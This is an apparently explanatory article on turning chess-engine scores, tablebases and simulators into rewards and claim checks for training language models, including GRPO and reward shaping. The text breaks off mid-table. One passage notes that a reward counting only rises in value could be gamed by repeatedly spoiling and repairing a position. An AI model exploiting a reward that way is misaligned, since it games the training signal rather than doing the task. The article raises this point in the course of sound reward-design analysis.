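# Using game engines and simulators to train and check language-model reasoning

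## What a computed state value is, and how it can train a language model

A chess engine is a program that scores chess positions and finds strong moves. The best known is Stockfish, which is free and open-source. A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can write fluently about a chess position while getting wrong where the pieces stand. Researchers have begun to use chess engines to improve language models, and to do something similar with simulators of physical systems. The numbers these programs compute can be used to reward a model's answers, to help produce the text it trains on, or to check the claims it makes on the way to an answer. Much of this work uses chess. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2025) give three reasons: language models are bad at the game, data is plentiful, and an engine can verify moves at a superhuman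 level.

### One position, twenty scores

In one chess endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. Both kings are trapped behind their own pawns, so a rook that safely reaches the far edge of the board gives checkmate. White can do this now by moving the rook to e8 (Re8 in chess notation).

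A human annotator would write only "Re8", but an engine can score all twenty legal moves in this position. (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves at roughly thirty.) On a scale from 0 to 100 for White's chances, Re8 gets 100. Seven moves get 0. Six of these move the rook up the e-file but stop short of e8, which lets Black force mate: after Re7, for instance, Black checks on b1, White's rook has to return to e1 to block, and Black captures it with mate. The seventh moves the rook to b1, where Black captures it, also with mate. The other twelve moves, such as the pawn move h3, lead to a roughly level ending and should get about 50. Anyone with a board can verify the 100 and the zeros, but the 50 is an estimate, and an engine would give those twelve moves slightly different scores.

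The engine gives a line of play with each score, such as the sequence after Re7 above. Chess programmers call the line an engine ranks best for both sides the principal variation. The human label includes neither scores nor lines of play. It marks h3 and Re7 as equally wrong, though one keeps the game level and the other loses it in two moves.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying things and receiving rewards. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) lists what a chess state must include: where the pieces are, whose turn it is, whether kings and rooks have moved (which governs castling), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Shannon left out the rule about repeated positions for simplicity.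 FEN, the text notation most chess papers use for positions, also omits the history needed for that rule, so the usual "state" is very slightly incomplete. In chess, an *action* is one legal move.

A *state value*, $V(s)$, is a number for how good a state is, usually the expected result when play continues in a stated way. An *action value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the same kind of number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The twenty scores above are action values. The *advantage* is the difference between the two,

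$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as how much better an action is than the average at that state.

A state value depends on how the players are assumed to play. If both sides play as well as possible, the state value of the ending is 100, because White will mate. If White instead picks this one move uniformly at random from the twenty, and both sides play well afterwards, the state value is the average of the action values, $(100 + 12 \times 50 + 7 \times 0)/20 = 35$. Measured against this random baseline, Re8 has an advantage of +65, h3 of +15 and Re7 of −35. Measured against perfect play, their advantages are 0, −50 and −100. So h3 is better than the random player's average move but much worse than the best one. Papers do not always make clear which baseline they use.

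Stockfish scores a chess position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a formula converts that score into a *win rate*, an estimated chance of winning. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it gives no centipawn score, so Ruoss and colleagues set the win rate to 100% by hand.

Computed scores go back to the same paper by Shannon. He observed that an exact evaluation of a chess position could take only three values (won, drawn or lost), and that finding it from the opening position by following every line to the end would require examining some $10^{120}$ variations. He instead proposed an approximate function that counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, deducts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, adds a tenth of a point per legal move, and takes the difference between the two sides. For the ending above, the terms he wrote out sum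 to zero because material, pawns and the number of legal moves all match, yet White mates on the next move. Shannon knew that such a formula fails in the middle of an exchange, so his program was to look ahead first, assuming the opponent always finds the most damaging reply, and apply the formula to the positions it reached. In his worked example, three White moves score +1, −7 and −6, which are in effect action values. Later engines such as IBM's Deep Blue also combined search and evaluation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Stockfish now uses a neural network too, though Ruoss and colleagues note that the one in Stockfish 16 learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish with human chess heuristics built in, so its evaluation still derives partly from human rules of thumb.

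### How the numbers reach the model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. The later stages that make it useful are called post-training, and computed values can be used in two of them.

The simpler one is *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, which makes each token in a set of example texts more probable. An engine can supply the examples. One of the datasets that Dionisopoulos and colleagues built gives the model a board and asks for the best line of play, four to six single moves long, followed by the change in the engine's score that the line should bring. However, SFT of this kind does not give partial credit for a near miss. If the example text has Re8, training treats h3 and Re7 alike as not the next token,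 so the twenty scores are reduced to a single label.

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert reduces the whole family of methods to one expression,

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the answer $a$ more probable given the prompt $s$, and $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. (The prompt is now the state and the written answer is the action, so these terms don't mean exactly what they did in chess.) When a program can check the answer automatically, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample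 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to supply the reasoning that leads to the reference answer. Training that rewards only the final answer and doesn't score the text before it is called *outcome-only training*.

A score of 0.5 is good in a hard position and poor in an easy one, so each answer's score needs to be compared with what the model would get on average in that position. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate this average. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, uses the average score of a group of answers instead. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the program scores them all, and each answer's $\Psi$ is its score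 minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

In chess, if the reward is the action value of the chosen move, the group average estimates the state value for this particular model, and an answer's distance from that average estimates the advantage, in the sense that gave h3 its +15. *RePO* (2025) points out that a prompt contributes almost nothing to GRPO training when all the answers in its group earn the same reward, because every distance is then zero. With a reward of 1 for the best move and 0 for any other, this happens whenever the whole group misses Re8.

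### Two meanings of "dense"

A natural remedy is to let the reward take more values. Researchers call such a reward "dense", but they also use that word for something else.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, contrast a "sparse" reward, which is 1 if the model's move matches the best move and 0 if not, with a "dense" reward, which is the estimated chance of winning after the model's chosen move. The model receives either reward once per answer, and the two differ only in how many values they can take. Dionisopoulos and colleagues use "dense" for a reward given for every move of a game, equal to the change in the engine's evaluation from one position to the next. Here "dense" refers to how often rewards arrive, although these rewards also take many values.

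A *graded reward* can take many values, so a near miss earns more than a blunder. It suits problems whose solutions have, as Shannon put it, "a continuous range of 'quality' from the best down to the worst". A *step-level reward* goes to parts of the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its final answer, and not only to the answer. (A step here is a part of the trace, not a move in a game, since a model can write a page of reasoning about one move.) A reward can have either property without the other. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) use step-level rewards, some graded and some not. They first teach the model a fixed format so that a simple program can extract *claims*, statements it can compare with computed facts, from the trace. A claim that a move captures something or gives check is either right or wrong. A claimed win rate earns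 full credit if it is within a tolerance of the engine's figure, and the credit falls linearly to zero as the claim moves further off.

In the ending above, the four combinations look like this:

| | One reward per answer | Several rewards within one trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Two values** | Does the move match the best move? Re8 earns 1; h3 and Re7 both earn 0. | Is the claim true? "Re8 gives check" earns 1; "Re8 captures a pawn" earns 0. |
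| **Graded** | What is the chance of winning after the move? Re8 earns 1, h3 about 0.5, Re7 earns 0. | How close is the claimed number? "After h3 White's win rate is 55%" earns more than "after h3 it is 90%". |

The right-hand column covers two arrangements. Kim and colleagues add a weighted sum of the claim scores to the reward for the move, so the whole trace receives one total. The step-by-step variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* places each score at the end of its own step, and a token gets credit only for the steps that finish at or after it. Only the second arrangement gives any information about where in the trace a fault lies. Step scores can come from a learned model, as they do in *DeepSeekMath*, or from human annotators. A chess engine or a rulebook removes the need for either when a program can decide whether the claim is true.

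### Checking, and the difference between an engine and a simulator

A program can check a language model's claims without being used to train the model. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for chess commentary written by language models. In one example, the commentary claims that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The first part is true, but the queen does not attack b4 from e4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file, so under their rule the whole claim counts as false. Statements about plans or the coordination of pieces cannot be broken down into lookups such as these, so Hebbar and colleagues use notes by human experts to check them.

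The three lookups needed the rules of chess, which determine which pieces attack which and what position follows from each move, but not an engine's score. A program that contains only such rules is a *simulator*. It computes how a system changes over time but doesn't rate one state as better than another. Dionisopoulos and colleagues use a notation in which a transition function gives the next state and a separate engine value scores it. Their transition includes the opponent's reply, so the next state also depends on how the opponent plays. An engine both computes states and scores them, and the difference is easy to miss in chess because the rules themselves define winning.

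A simulator can compute from a thrown ball's position and velocity that it lands 4.2 metres away, but physics has no rule about winning, so whether that is good depends on where somebody wanted the ball to land. If the target is a basket 5 metres away, the throw misses by 0.8 metres, and the reward can be graded by the size of the miss. If someone can still act on the ball before it lands, the state value also depends on how that person will act, just as White's 100 became 35 when the player changed. Whoever builds the reward has to choose both the goal and how that person is assumed to act, because the simulator provides neither.

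## Producing the values: solvers, engines and fast approximations

Programmers have worked out whether each chess position with only a few pieces is won, drawn or lost with best play, so nobody has to estimate these values. The results are stored in files called *tablebases*.

The computation works backwards from finished games. For king and rook against king, for example, a program lists every possible position and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move and each stalemate as drawn. It then marks a position as won if any move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won position. The program repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

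After that, looking up a value is quick, and the answer is right. The main drawback is storage. The widely used Syzygy tablebases stop at seven pieces, including kings, and fill more than 16 terabytes. They don't cover the rook ending with the twenty scores, which has ten pieces. A win-draw-loss value also doesn't distinguish a draw that any beginner would hold from one that takes ten exact moves.

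### How an engine scores a position

With more pieces on the board, a program has to stop somewhere and estimate. An engine like Stockfish builds a tree of the available moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. At the ends of the branches (the leaves) it applies an evaluation function, which in Stockfish is now a neural network. Then it passes the values back up the tree, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for that player. Let $e(s)$ be the evaluation of position $s$ for the player to move, and $s_a$ the position after move $a$. A search of depth $d$ computes

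$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_a \left[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\right].$$

The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Checkmates and draws keep their exact values wherever they occur. Depth counts single moves by either side, which chess programmers call plies.

The score of the losing move Re7 depends on search depth. Suppose the evaluation only counts material. After Re7, each side has a rook and three pawns, so the position looks level. It still looks level after Black checks on b1 and White's rook returns to e1 to block. On the fourth ply, Black captures on e1 and gives checkmate. A three-ply search therefore scores Re7 at about 50, while a four-ply search scores it at 0.

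Engines reduce this problem by searching further when a position is in the middle of a tactical sequence. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a small search program that does this and uses Stockfish's network to evaluate the leaves. It searches three plies in full, then follows captures for up to eight more plies, along with non-capturing checks for the first two of those. During these extra plies, a player who isn't in check may also stop and accept the current evaluation. In the rook ending, this program would find the capture on e1 just after the three full plies.

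To avoid searching every line, Stockfish also uses *alpha-beta pruning*, which abandons a move once a reply proves it worse than a move already examined. If the search has already found that h3 keeps White level, Black's check on b1 is enough to reject Re7, and the search can skip Black's other nineteen replies. Pruning doesn't change the best move's score, but it gives only an upper limit on the score of a rejected move. Anyone who wants reliable scores for all twenty moves has to request them, which takes extra computation.

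Stockfish plays better when it examines more positions, called nodes, before each move. Its strength can be measured in Elo, a rating scale on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much in games between them. Bhaskar and colleagues list Stockfish's rating as 1978 with 10 nodes per move, 2085 with 100, 2597 with 1,000 and 2838 with 3,000. They use 100,000 nodes for their training labels.

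### Why two runs can disagree

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Stockfish's scores as deterministic given fixed analysis settings. That condition is easy to break, most often by using a time limit. Fifty milliseconds allows more search on a fast machine than on a slow or busy one, and as Re7 shows, one extra ply can turn a level score into a lost one. A different version of the engine may have a different evaluation network and so give different scores. If several processor threads share one search, small timing differences change which thread reaches a position first, and therefore which results the others can reuse.

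An engine keeps positions it has already searched in memory, so the order of queries can also affect the scores. Ruoss and colleagues did not clear this memory between the moves of one position, and they note that the moves scored first therefore got less accurate evaluations. Bhaskar and colleagues clear it before each new query in the searches that judge their example analyses. A fixed number of nodes, a single thread, a fixed version and an empty memory should make a score repeatable, though not necessarily correct.

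### Self-taught networks

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero and trained the same way. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Leela combines the network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation goes down the tree, favouring moves that the network rates as likely or that have done well so far, until it reaches a new position. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move that led to it. A move's score is therefore an average over the continuations examined, whereas Stockfish reports the value of the single best line. KataGo works in much the same way for Go, and estimates both the chance of winning and the winning margin in points.

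These engines are very strong. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites rating-list scores from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though ratings from different lists and tournaments are not comparable. For labelling, the drawback is that most simulations go to promising moves. If a position has thirty legal moves, a bad move may get only one or two of four hundred simulations, and the move to be labelled is often a bad one that a language model has just played.

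### ChessBench and its surrogate

The largest set of engine scores used in this work is ChessBench, which Ruoss and colleagues made from 10 million games that people played on Lichess in February 2023. Removing duplicate positions left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each position and another 50 on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion action values (scores for moves), or about 29 per position. Without parallel processing, the action values alone would take 8,864 days of engine time, a little over 24 years. (The paper's appendix gives 8,680 days, which follows from rounding the count down to 15 billion.) The state values (scores for positions) would add about 307 days.

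Ruoss and colleagues then trained networks to predict the scores without searching. Such a network is a *surrogate*, a fast learned model that imitates a slower program. The largest has 270 million parameters and takes as input one move and a position written out character by character. It assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100%, then averages over them to estimate the win rate after the move. Training took 10 million steps on 128 of Google's TPU chips, or about 2.7 passes over the data.

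They compared it with the engine that labelled its data and with several others:

| Program | Elo in their tournament | Puzzles solved | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the labeller) | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
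| Leela's value network without search | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Surrogate, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| Surrogate, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% | 15 ms |

The large surrogate is about 27 times as fast as its labeller but 412 Elo points weaker, so by the usual formula it would score about 9% against the labeller. It fails about one puzzle in 22, compared with one in 500 for the labeller. On Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to programs each resulted from a single tactical blunder. Such errors are to be expected from a network that doesn't search, since the value of a move like Re7 depends on a precise line several plies long.

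Playing strength is not quite the right test for a source of graded rewards, though, because a player needs only the best move, while a graded reward needs sensible scores for the others as well. *ROOK* (Rahn, Jitsev and Sun, 2025) lists the large surrogate as picking the engine's best move 69.4% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues also measured how well a 9-million-parameter version, trained on a tenth of the games, matched the engine's ordering of all legal moves. The rank correlation was about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the mismatch must come from moves so close in value that their order hardly matters, but the correlation is low for a reward source that is supposed to grade near misses.

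The surrogate has two other limits as a reward. First, it also returns numbers for illegal moves, and nothing in training made those numbers meaningful. When Ruoss and colleagues let an action-value network choose among all possible moves, legal or not, it chose a legal move in 10.5% of puzzle positions and in almost no other positions. A rules program therefore has to check the move first. Second, the surrogate is less reliable in unfamiliar positions. The small version's Lichess rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

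Hwang and colleagues (2025) queried the large surrogate for graded rewards during GRPO training. Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ChessBench's 10,000 puzzles as a test set but took their rewards from Stockfish.

### Averages over played-out games

The crudest way to estimate a position's value, which needs no engine, is to play it to the end many times, with moves chosen at random or by a model, and average the results. The average is noisy. If the true value is 50%, 100 games give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes 10,000 games.

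Even with more games, the estimate still depends on who is playing. After Re7 Black has twenty legal replies, and only the check on b1 forces mate. A random player misses it 19 times out of 20, so random play makes Re7 look far better than its true value of 0. An average over a language model's own play can serve as the baseline for its advantages, as the group average does in GRPO, but it is a poor guide to whether the move was sound.

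### What to score, and how deeply

Lichess publishes a database of positions already labelled with Stockfish's analysis. According to Kim and colleagues, each entry has the position, a list of moves with centipawn scores or forced mates, and the principal variation. Lichess's puzzle database gives positions and their solutions but no engine scores, so Kim and colleagues had to run Stockfish on their puzzles, to depth 25 for the 50,000 training puzzles and depth 30 for the 2,000 they held out.

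Test data is often labelled using more search than training data. Bhaskar and colleagues use 100,000 nodes for training and a million for testing. Deeper search may not improve training much. Ruoss and colleagues trained the same small network on labels made with 50, 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds per move, and its puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.3% and 85.4%, with the lowest figure at 500 milliseconds. But a network of 9 million parameters may be too small to benefit from better labels, so the result doesn't settle whether deeper search helps when the score is used as a reward and acts on the model directly.

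Test labels should also come from a different source than the training labels, but practice is weaker on this point. Zhang and colleagues grade full games with a separate analyser, but it is also Stockfish, run at depth 20. A deeper search corrects mistakes caused by stopping too early, but not errors in an evaluation network that both searches share. Leela would be a more independent source, as would a tablebase once few enough pieces remain. The results of complete games are also independent, since the rules determine them.

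How many moves to score depends on the use. Ruoss and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues score every legal move, while Rahn and colleagues kept only the top five for each of up to 40 million positions. In the rook ending, a top-five list would contain Re8 and four of the twelve level moves. If h3 is not among the four, the list does not distinguish it from Re7. That may be acceptable for training text about good moves, but a reward has to cover any move the model plays. Scoring every move also weakens play for a given amount of computing time. In the table, Stockfish rates 224 points higher when it can divide 1.5 seconds freely among moves than when it must spread about the same time evenly over all of them.

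The number of scores seems to matter most when training a surrogate. Ruoss and colleagues got a much stronger player from action values than from state values when both came from the same number of games. When they used 40 million scores for each, the difference in strength disappeared, although action values still gave a better ordering of moves.

The choice of positions can matter more than any of this. When Ruoss and colleagues sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, with common openings repeated many times, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A puzzle has one correct line, and leaving it makes the position much worse, whereas in ordinary play several moves are often about equally good. In each round of training, Bhaskar and colleagues combine 210,000 positions from human games (at most six per game), 115,000 from puzzles, and 50,000 to 100,000 from games between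 the current model and Stockfish. From the last group they keep every position where the player to move made a mistake, and an eighth of the rest. They also remove any position that appears in their test sets. Ruoss and colleagues chose not to do this for their ordinary test games, where 14.7% of positions also occur in the training data.

Scores computed in advance can be reused with little computation, while an engine running during training can score positions the model itself reaches. Zhang and colleagues tried both and found that a fixed dataset gave better puzzle accuracy, while live games against an engine gave better play in full games. But their fixed dataset follows that of Hwang and colleagues, who took their positions from puzzles. The two arrangements therefore probably also differed in the kind of position, and that difference could explain the whole result.

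### A labelling budget

Suppose someone wants to score every legal move in 100,000 training positions, searching 100,000 nodes per move, and in 1,000 test positions, searching a million nodes per move. Assume that each position has 29 legal moves and that the engine runs on one processor core at a million nodes per second, which is the right order of magnitude for Stockfish on recent hardware.

$$\text{training: } \frac{100{,}000 \times 29 \times 100{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 290{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 81 \text{ core-hours}$$

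$$\text{test: } \frac{1{,}000 \times 29 \times 1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 29{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ core-hours}$$

A machine with 32 cores would finish in under three hours. At an assumed price of five cents per core-hour, the whole set would cost about $4.50. At 57 milliseconds per position, the large surrogate would take roughly an hour and a half on one TPU for the training positions.

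Hwang and colleagues trained on 19,200 positions, few enough that speed is a weak reason to accept the surrogate's errors. At ChessBench's 50 milliseconds per move, a single core could have scored every legal move in those positions in just under eight hours. The surrogate makes more sense when training keeps producing new positions, or when there are hundreds of millions of positions, as there were in ChessBench.

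## Choosing the number to reward

Once an engine has scored all twenty moves in the rook ending, someone has to turn the scores into a reward. The usual options all rank Re8 highest and differ mainly in how much credit they give a near miss. The table compares them for Re8 (which mates), h3 (which keeps the game level) and Re7 (which loses).

| Reward | Re8 | h3 | Re7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move or not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
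| Rank among the legal moves, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.37 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Centipawns | none (mate) | about 0 | none (mate) |
| Win rate after the move | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Advantage over a random player | +65 | +15 | −35 |
| Change in value, assuming best play | 0 | −50 | −100 |

Dionisopoulos and colleagues reward moves by rank, sorting the legal moves by engine score and giving the best move 1, the worst 0, and the others values in between. This needs no conversion between units and works for forced mates. But the twelve level moves fill places 2 to 13, so tiny differences between their engine scores can move the reward for h3 anywhere between 0.37 and 0.95. The reward drops by only 0.05 from the last level move to the first losing one. If every move in a position loses, the best of them still earns 1.

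Win rate, advantage and change in value have the same effect in GRPO when each answer contains one move, because they differ only by a constant for the position (35 or 100 in the table) and GRPO subtracts the group's average. For the four answers Re8, h3, h3 and Re7, all three give normalised scores of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward is instead 1 for the best move and 0 otherwise, the scores are +1.73 for Re8 and −0.58 for each of the others, so training discourages h3 as strongly as Re7.

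The constant does matter if some answers have no engine score. Suppose a program gives every illegal move a reward of 0. An illegal move then ties with Re7 if the rewards are win rates, but with Re8, the best move, if they are changes in value.

### From centipawns to win rate

A centipawn is worth more in some positions than in others. Lichess gives the example of a player who loses 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position and makes almost no difference in one that is already won or lost. It therefore converts centipawns (cp) into a win rate:

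$$\text{win rate} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\text{cp}}} - 1\right) = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\text{cp}}}.$$

The result is 50% at equality, 59.1% at +1 pawn, 86.3% at +5 and 90.1% at +6. Losing a pawn therefore lowers it by about 9 points when the position is equal and about 4 points at +6. The 300-centipawn loss lowers it by 25 points when the position is equal but by less than 5 at +10.

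This also means a model gets little credit for winning cleanly once it is far ahead. GRPO partly reverses this because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make a spread of 2 points count as much as a spread of 40. The division can also amplify small errors in the engine's scores.

Lichess uses a second formula to grade a player's moves. If a move lowers the win rate by $d$ points, its accuracy is $103.1668\,e^{-0.04354d} - 3.1669$. For h3, $d$ is 50 and the accuracy is 8.5%, so using accuracy as the reward would cut the credit for h3 from half that of Re8 to about a twelfth. Win rate and accuracy rank the moves in the same order, and neither is inherently the correct reward, so the choice depends on how much credit a near miss should get.

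The constant 0.00368208 comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) started with the more than 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022 and kept only those with at least eight minutes on the clock and no player rated below 2300. It excluded games that ended by time forfeit, by abandonment, or in a quick draw or loss, then fitted the curve to the remaining 75,000 data points.

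"Win rate" is a slightly misleading name for the result. The formula returns 50% at a score of 0.00, which Stockfish's FAQ describes as a nearly certain draw. Both can be right only if a draw counts as half a win, so the "win rate" is an expected result.

Stockfish's developers have also changed the centipawn itself, which is no longer tied to the value of a pawn. *WDL model*, the documentation of their win-draw-loss statistics, defines 100 centipawns as the advantage with which the engine wins half its games against itself, measured at move 32. The developers refit this scale from time to time. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a refit on about two million games, now based on the material left on the board, which turned a score of 78 centipawns into roughly 100. The Lichess formula converts 78 to 57.1% and 100 to 59.1%, so the same position gains about two percentage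 points. A dataset that mixes engine versions can contain many such differences. In *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a Lichess user noticed that the site's curve and Stockfish's did not match and asked which was still valid.

Papers also differ in how they convert an advantage in pawns to a win rate. Ruoss and colleagues used the Lichess formula for ChessBench. An example trace from Kim and colleagues gives a win rate of 87.03% for an advantage of 3.20 pawns, where the Lichess formula gives 76.5%. A claimed win rate of 77% would therefore be off by half a point under the Lichess formula but by ten points under the other conversion.

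### Whose play the value assumes

The Lichess curve predicts results between players rated about 2300 on the site, and stronger players score higher from the same advantage. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, fitted the same type of curve to about 4,500 recent tournament games, using only those in which at least one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were within 50 points. The constant roughly doubled, to 0.007545, and the new curve gives an expected result of 68% at +1 pawn, compared with 59% on Lichess. It overestimated results at +3 and above, so jk_182 preferred a curve with a different shape. When Stockfish plays itself from +1, it wins about half the games and draws nearly all the rest, for an expected result of about 75%. Some of the gap between these percentages may come from changes in the centipawn, since the fits used different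 engine versions, but most of it probably reflects the players' strength.

The assumption matters even more in endings that are hard to defend. Rook and bishop against rook, with no pawns, is usually a draw with best play, but the side without the bishop often has to find a series of difficult moves. Suppose that side can either capture the bishop, which leaves an easy rook-against-rook draw, or play another move, after which it draws only by finding five hard moves in a row. A tablebase scores both options at 50.

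If a player finds each hard move with probability $p$ and loses after any mistake, the second option is worth $50p^5$. That is about 39 for a player who finds 95% of such moves, 8 for one who finds 70%, and 0.1 for a weak language model that finds 30%. Capturing the bishop is still worth about 50 to all of them.

Which number to reward depends on what the model is supposed to learn. If it should learn to make true statements about positions, then "both moves draw" is correct and the tablebase is the right source. If it should learn to get good results in games, a reward that treats the two moves as equal leaves out the difference that will decide most of its games. The value under the model's own play includes that difference, but it changes as the model improves, so someone has to keep recomputing it. It is also too low for a winning sacrifice that the model doesn't yet know how to follow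 up.

An exact source can also give a coarser reward than an approximate one. A perfect solver returns only a win, a draw or a loss, so GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all keep the draw. Some tablebases also store the number of moves to mate, which grades wins and losses but not draws. Stockfish usually gives slightly different scores to moves that all draw. Some of those differences may reflect how hard the draw is to hold, and some are noise. They have little to do with how the engine itself would fare, since it draws 98% of games from positions it scores at 0.00, according to the fit that NextChessMove records.

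Engines that imitate people can estimate a position's value under typical human play. The best known is Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia is a set of networks trained on Lichess games to predict the move, good or bad, that a player of a given rating would make. To estimate how often players at that level hold the draw in the rook-and-bishop ending, one could play it out many times with Maia on both sides and average the results. The moves should be drawn at random from Maia's probabilities, because a program that always played the most likely move would never make a mistake that three in ten players make.

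### Adding up changes in value

When a model plays several moves and gets a reward after each one, the rewards add up, and a poor choice of number can make the total reward the wrong thing. Dionisopoulos and colleagues define the reward for move $t$ as

$$r_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the engine's evaluation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. They set it to 1. Over $T$ moves the discounted total is

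$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T V(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

Each intermediate value is added once and then subtracted once, so it cancels (the sum telescopes). Suppose that $\gamma$ is 1 and White's win rate goes from 50 to 60, then to 45, then to 100. The rewards are +10, −15 and +55, which add up to 50, the same as if White had gone straight to 100. If the program rewarded only the rises, the total would be 65, and a player could raise it further by repeatedly spoiling the position and repairing it.

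Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that adding a bonus of this form to the task's own reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The bonus for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The theorem holds because, by the cancellation above, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ if the final state has potential zero, and this sum is the same for every policy.

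The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and $\gamma$ to be the task's own discount factor. The bonus must be added to the task's reward at every step, even when the bonus is negative. If the task ends, every final state needs a potential of zero. If it never ends, the potential must be bounded and $\gamma$ must be below 1. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that for any bonus not of this form, there is some task in which it makes the wrong behaviour optimal.

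A full chess game can meet these conditions if the task's reward is the result of the game and the potential is the engine's win rate, set to zero once the game is over. Errors in the engine's scores may then slow learning, but they can't change which policy is best. This guarantee doesn't hold if training cuts the game off after ten moves and rewards only changes in value, because the total reward is then the engine's score for the last position minus its score for the first. It also doesn't hold for one-move answers, where no scores cancel and any error in the score becomes an error in the reward.

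Changes in value look odd when the values are exact and assume best play. The value of a position is then the value of its best move, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, so

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') \le 0.$$

The best move scores zero and every mistake scores below zero, as in the last row of the table. Lichess similarly explains that a player's own move can lower their win rate but never raise it, because a position with a good move in it was already good. Engine scores do sometimes rise after a move, either because the opponent replied badly or because the engine searched further from the new position and corrected its earlier estimate. With exact values, every move in a lost position scores zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish a move that delays mate for fifty moves from one that allows it at once.

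### When advantages are safe as step rewards

The same mathematics applies to the steps of a reasoning trace. The state is now the question plus the text so far, an action is the next reasoning step, and the value is the chance of a correct final answer if some policy finishes the trace. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) conclude that the advantages of any policy can safely serve as step rewards, but action values cannot.

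They show the problem with action values in a two-step example. The first step is either sharp or safe. After the sharp step, a good second step earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. After the safe step, a good second step earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. The best plan is the sharp step followed by a good second step. The policy that supplies the values always plays the sharp step and then a bad second step, so it earns 0.

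| Path | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, then good | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
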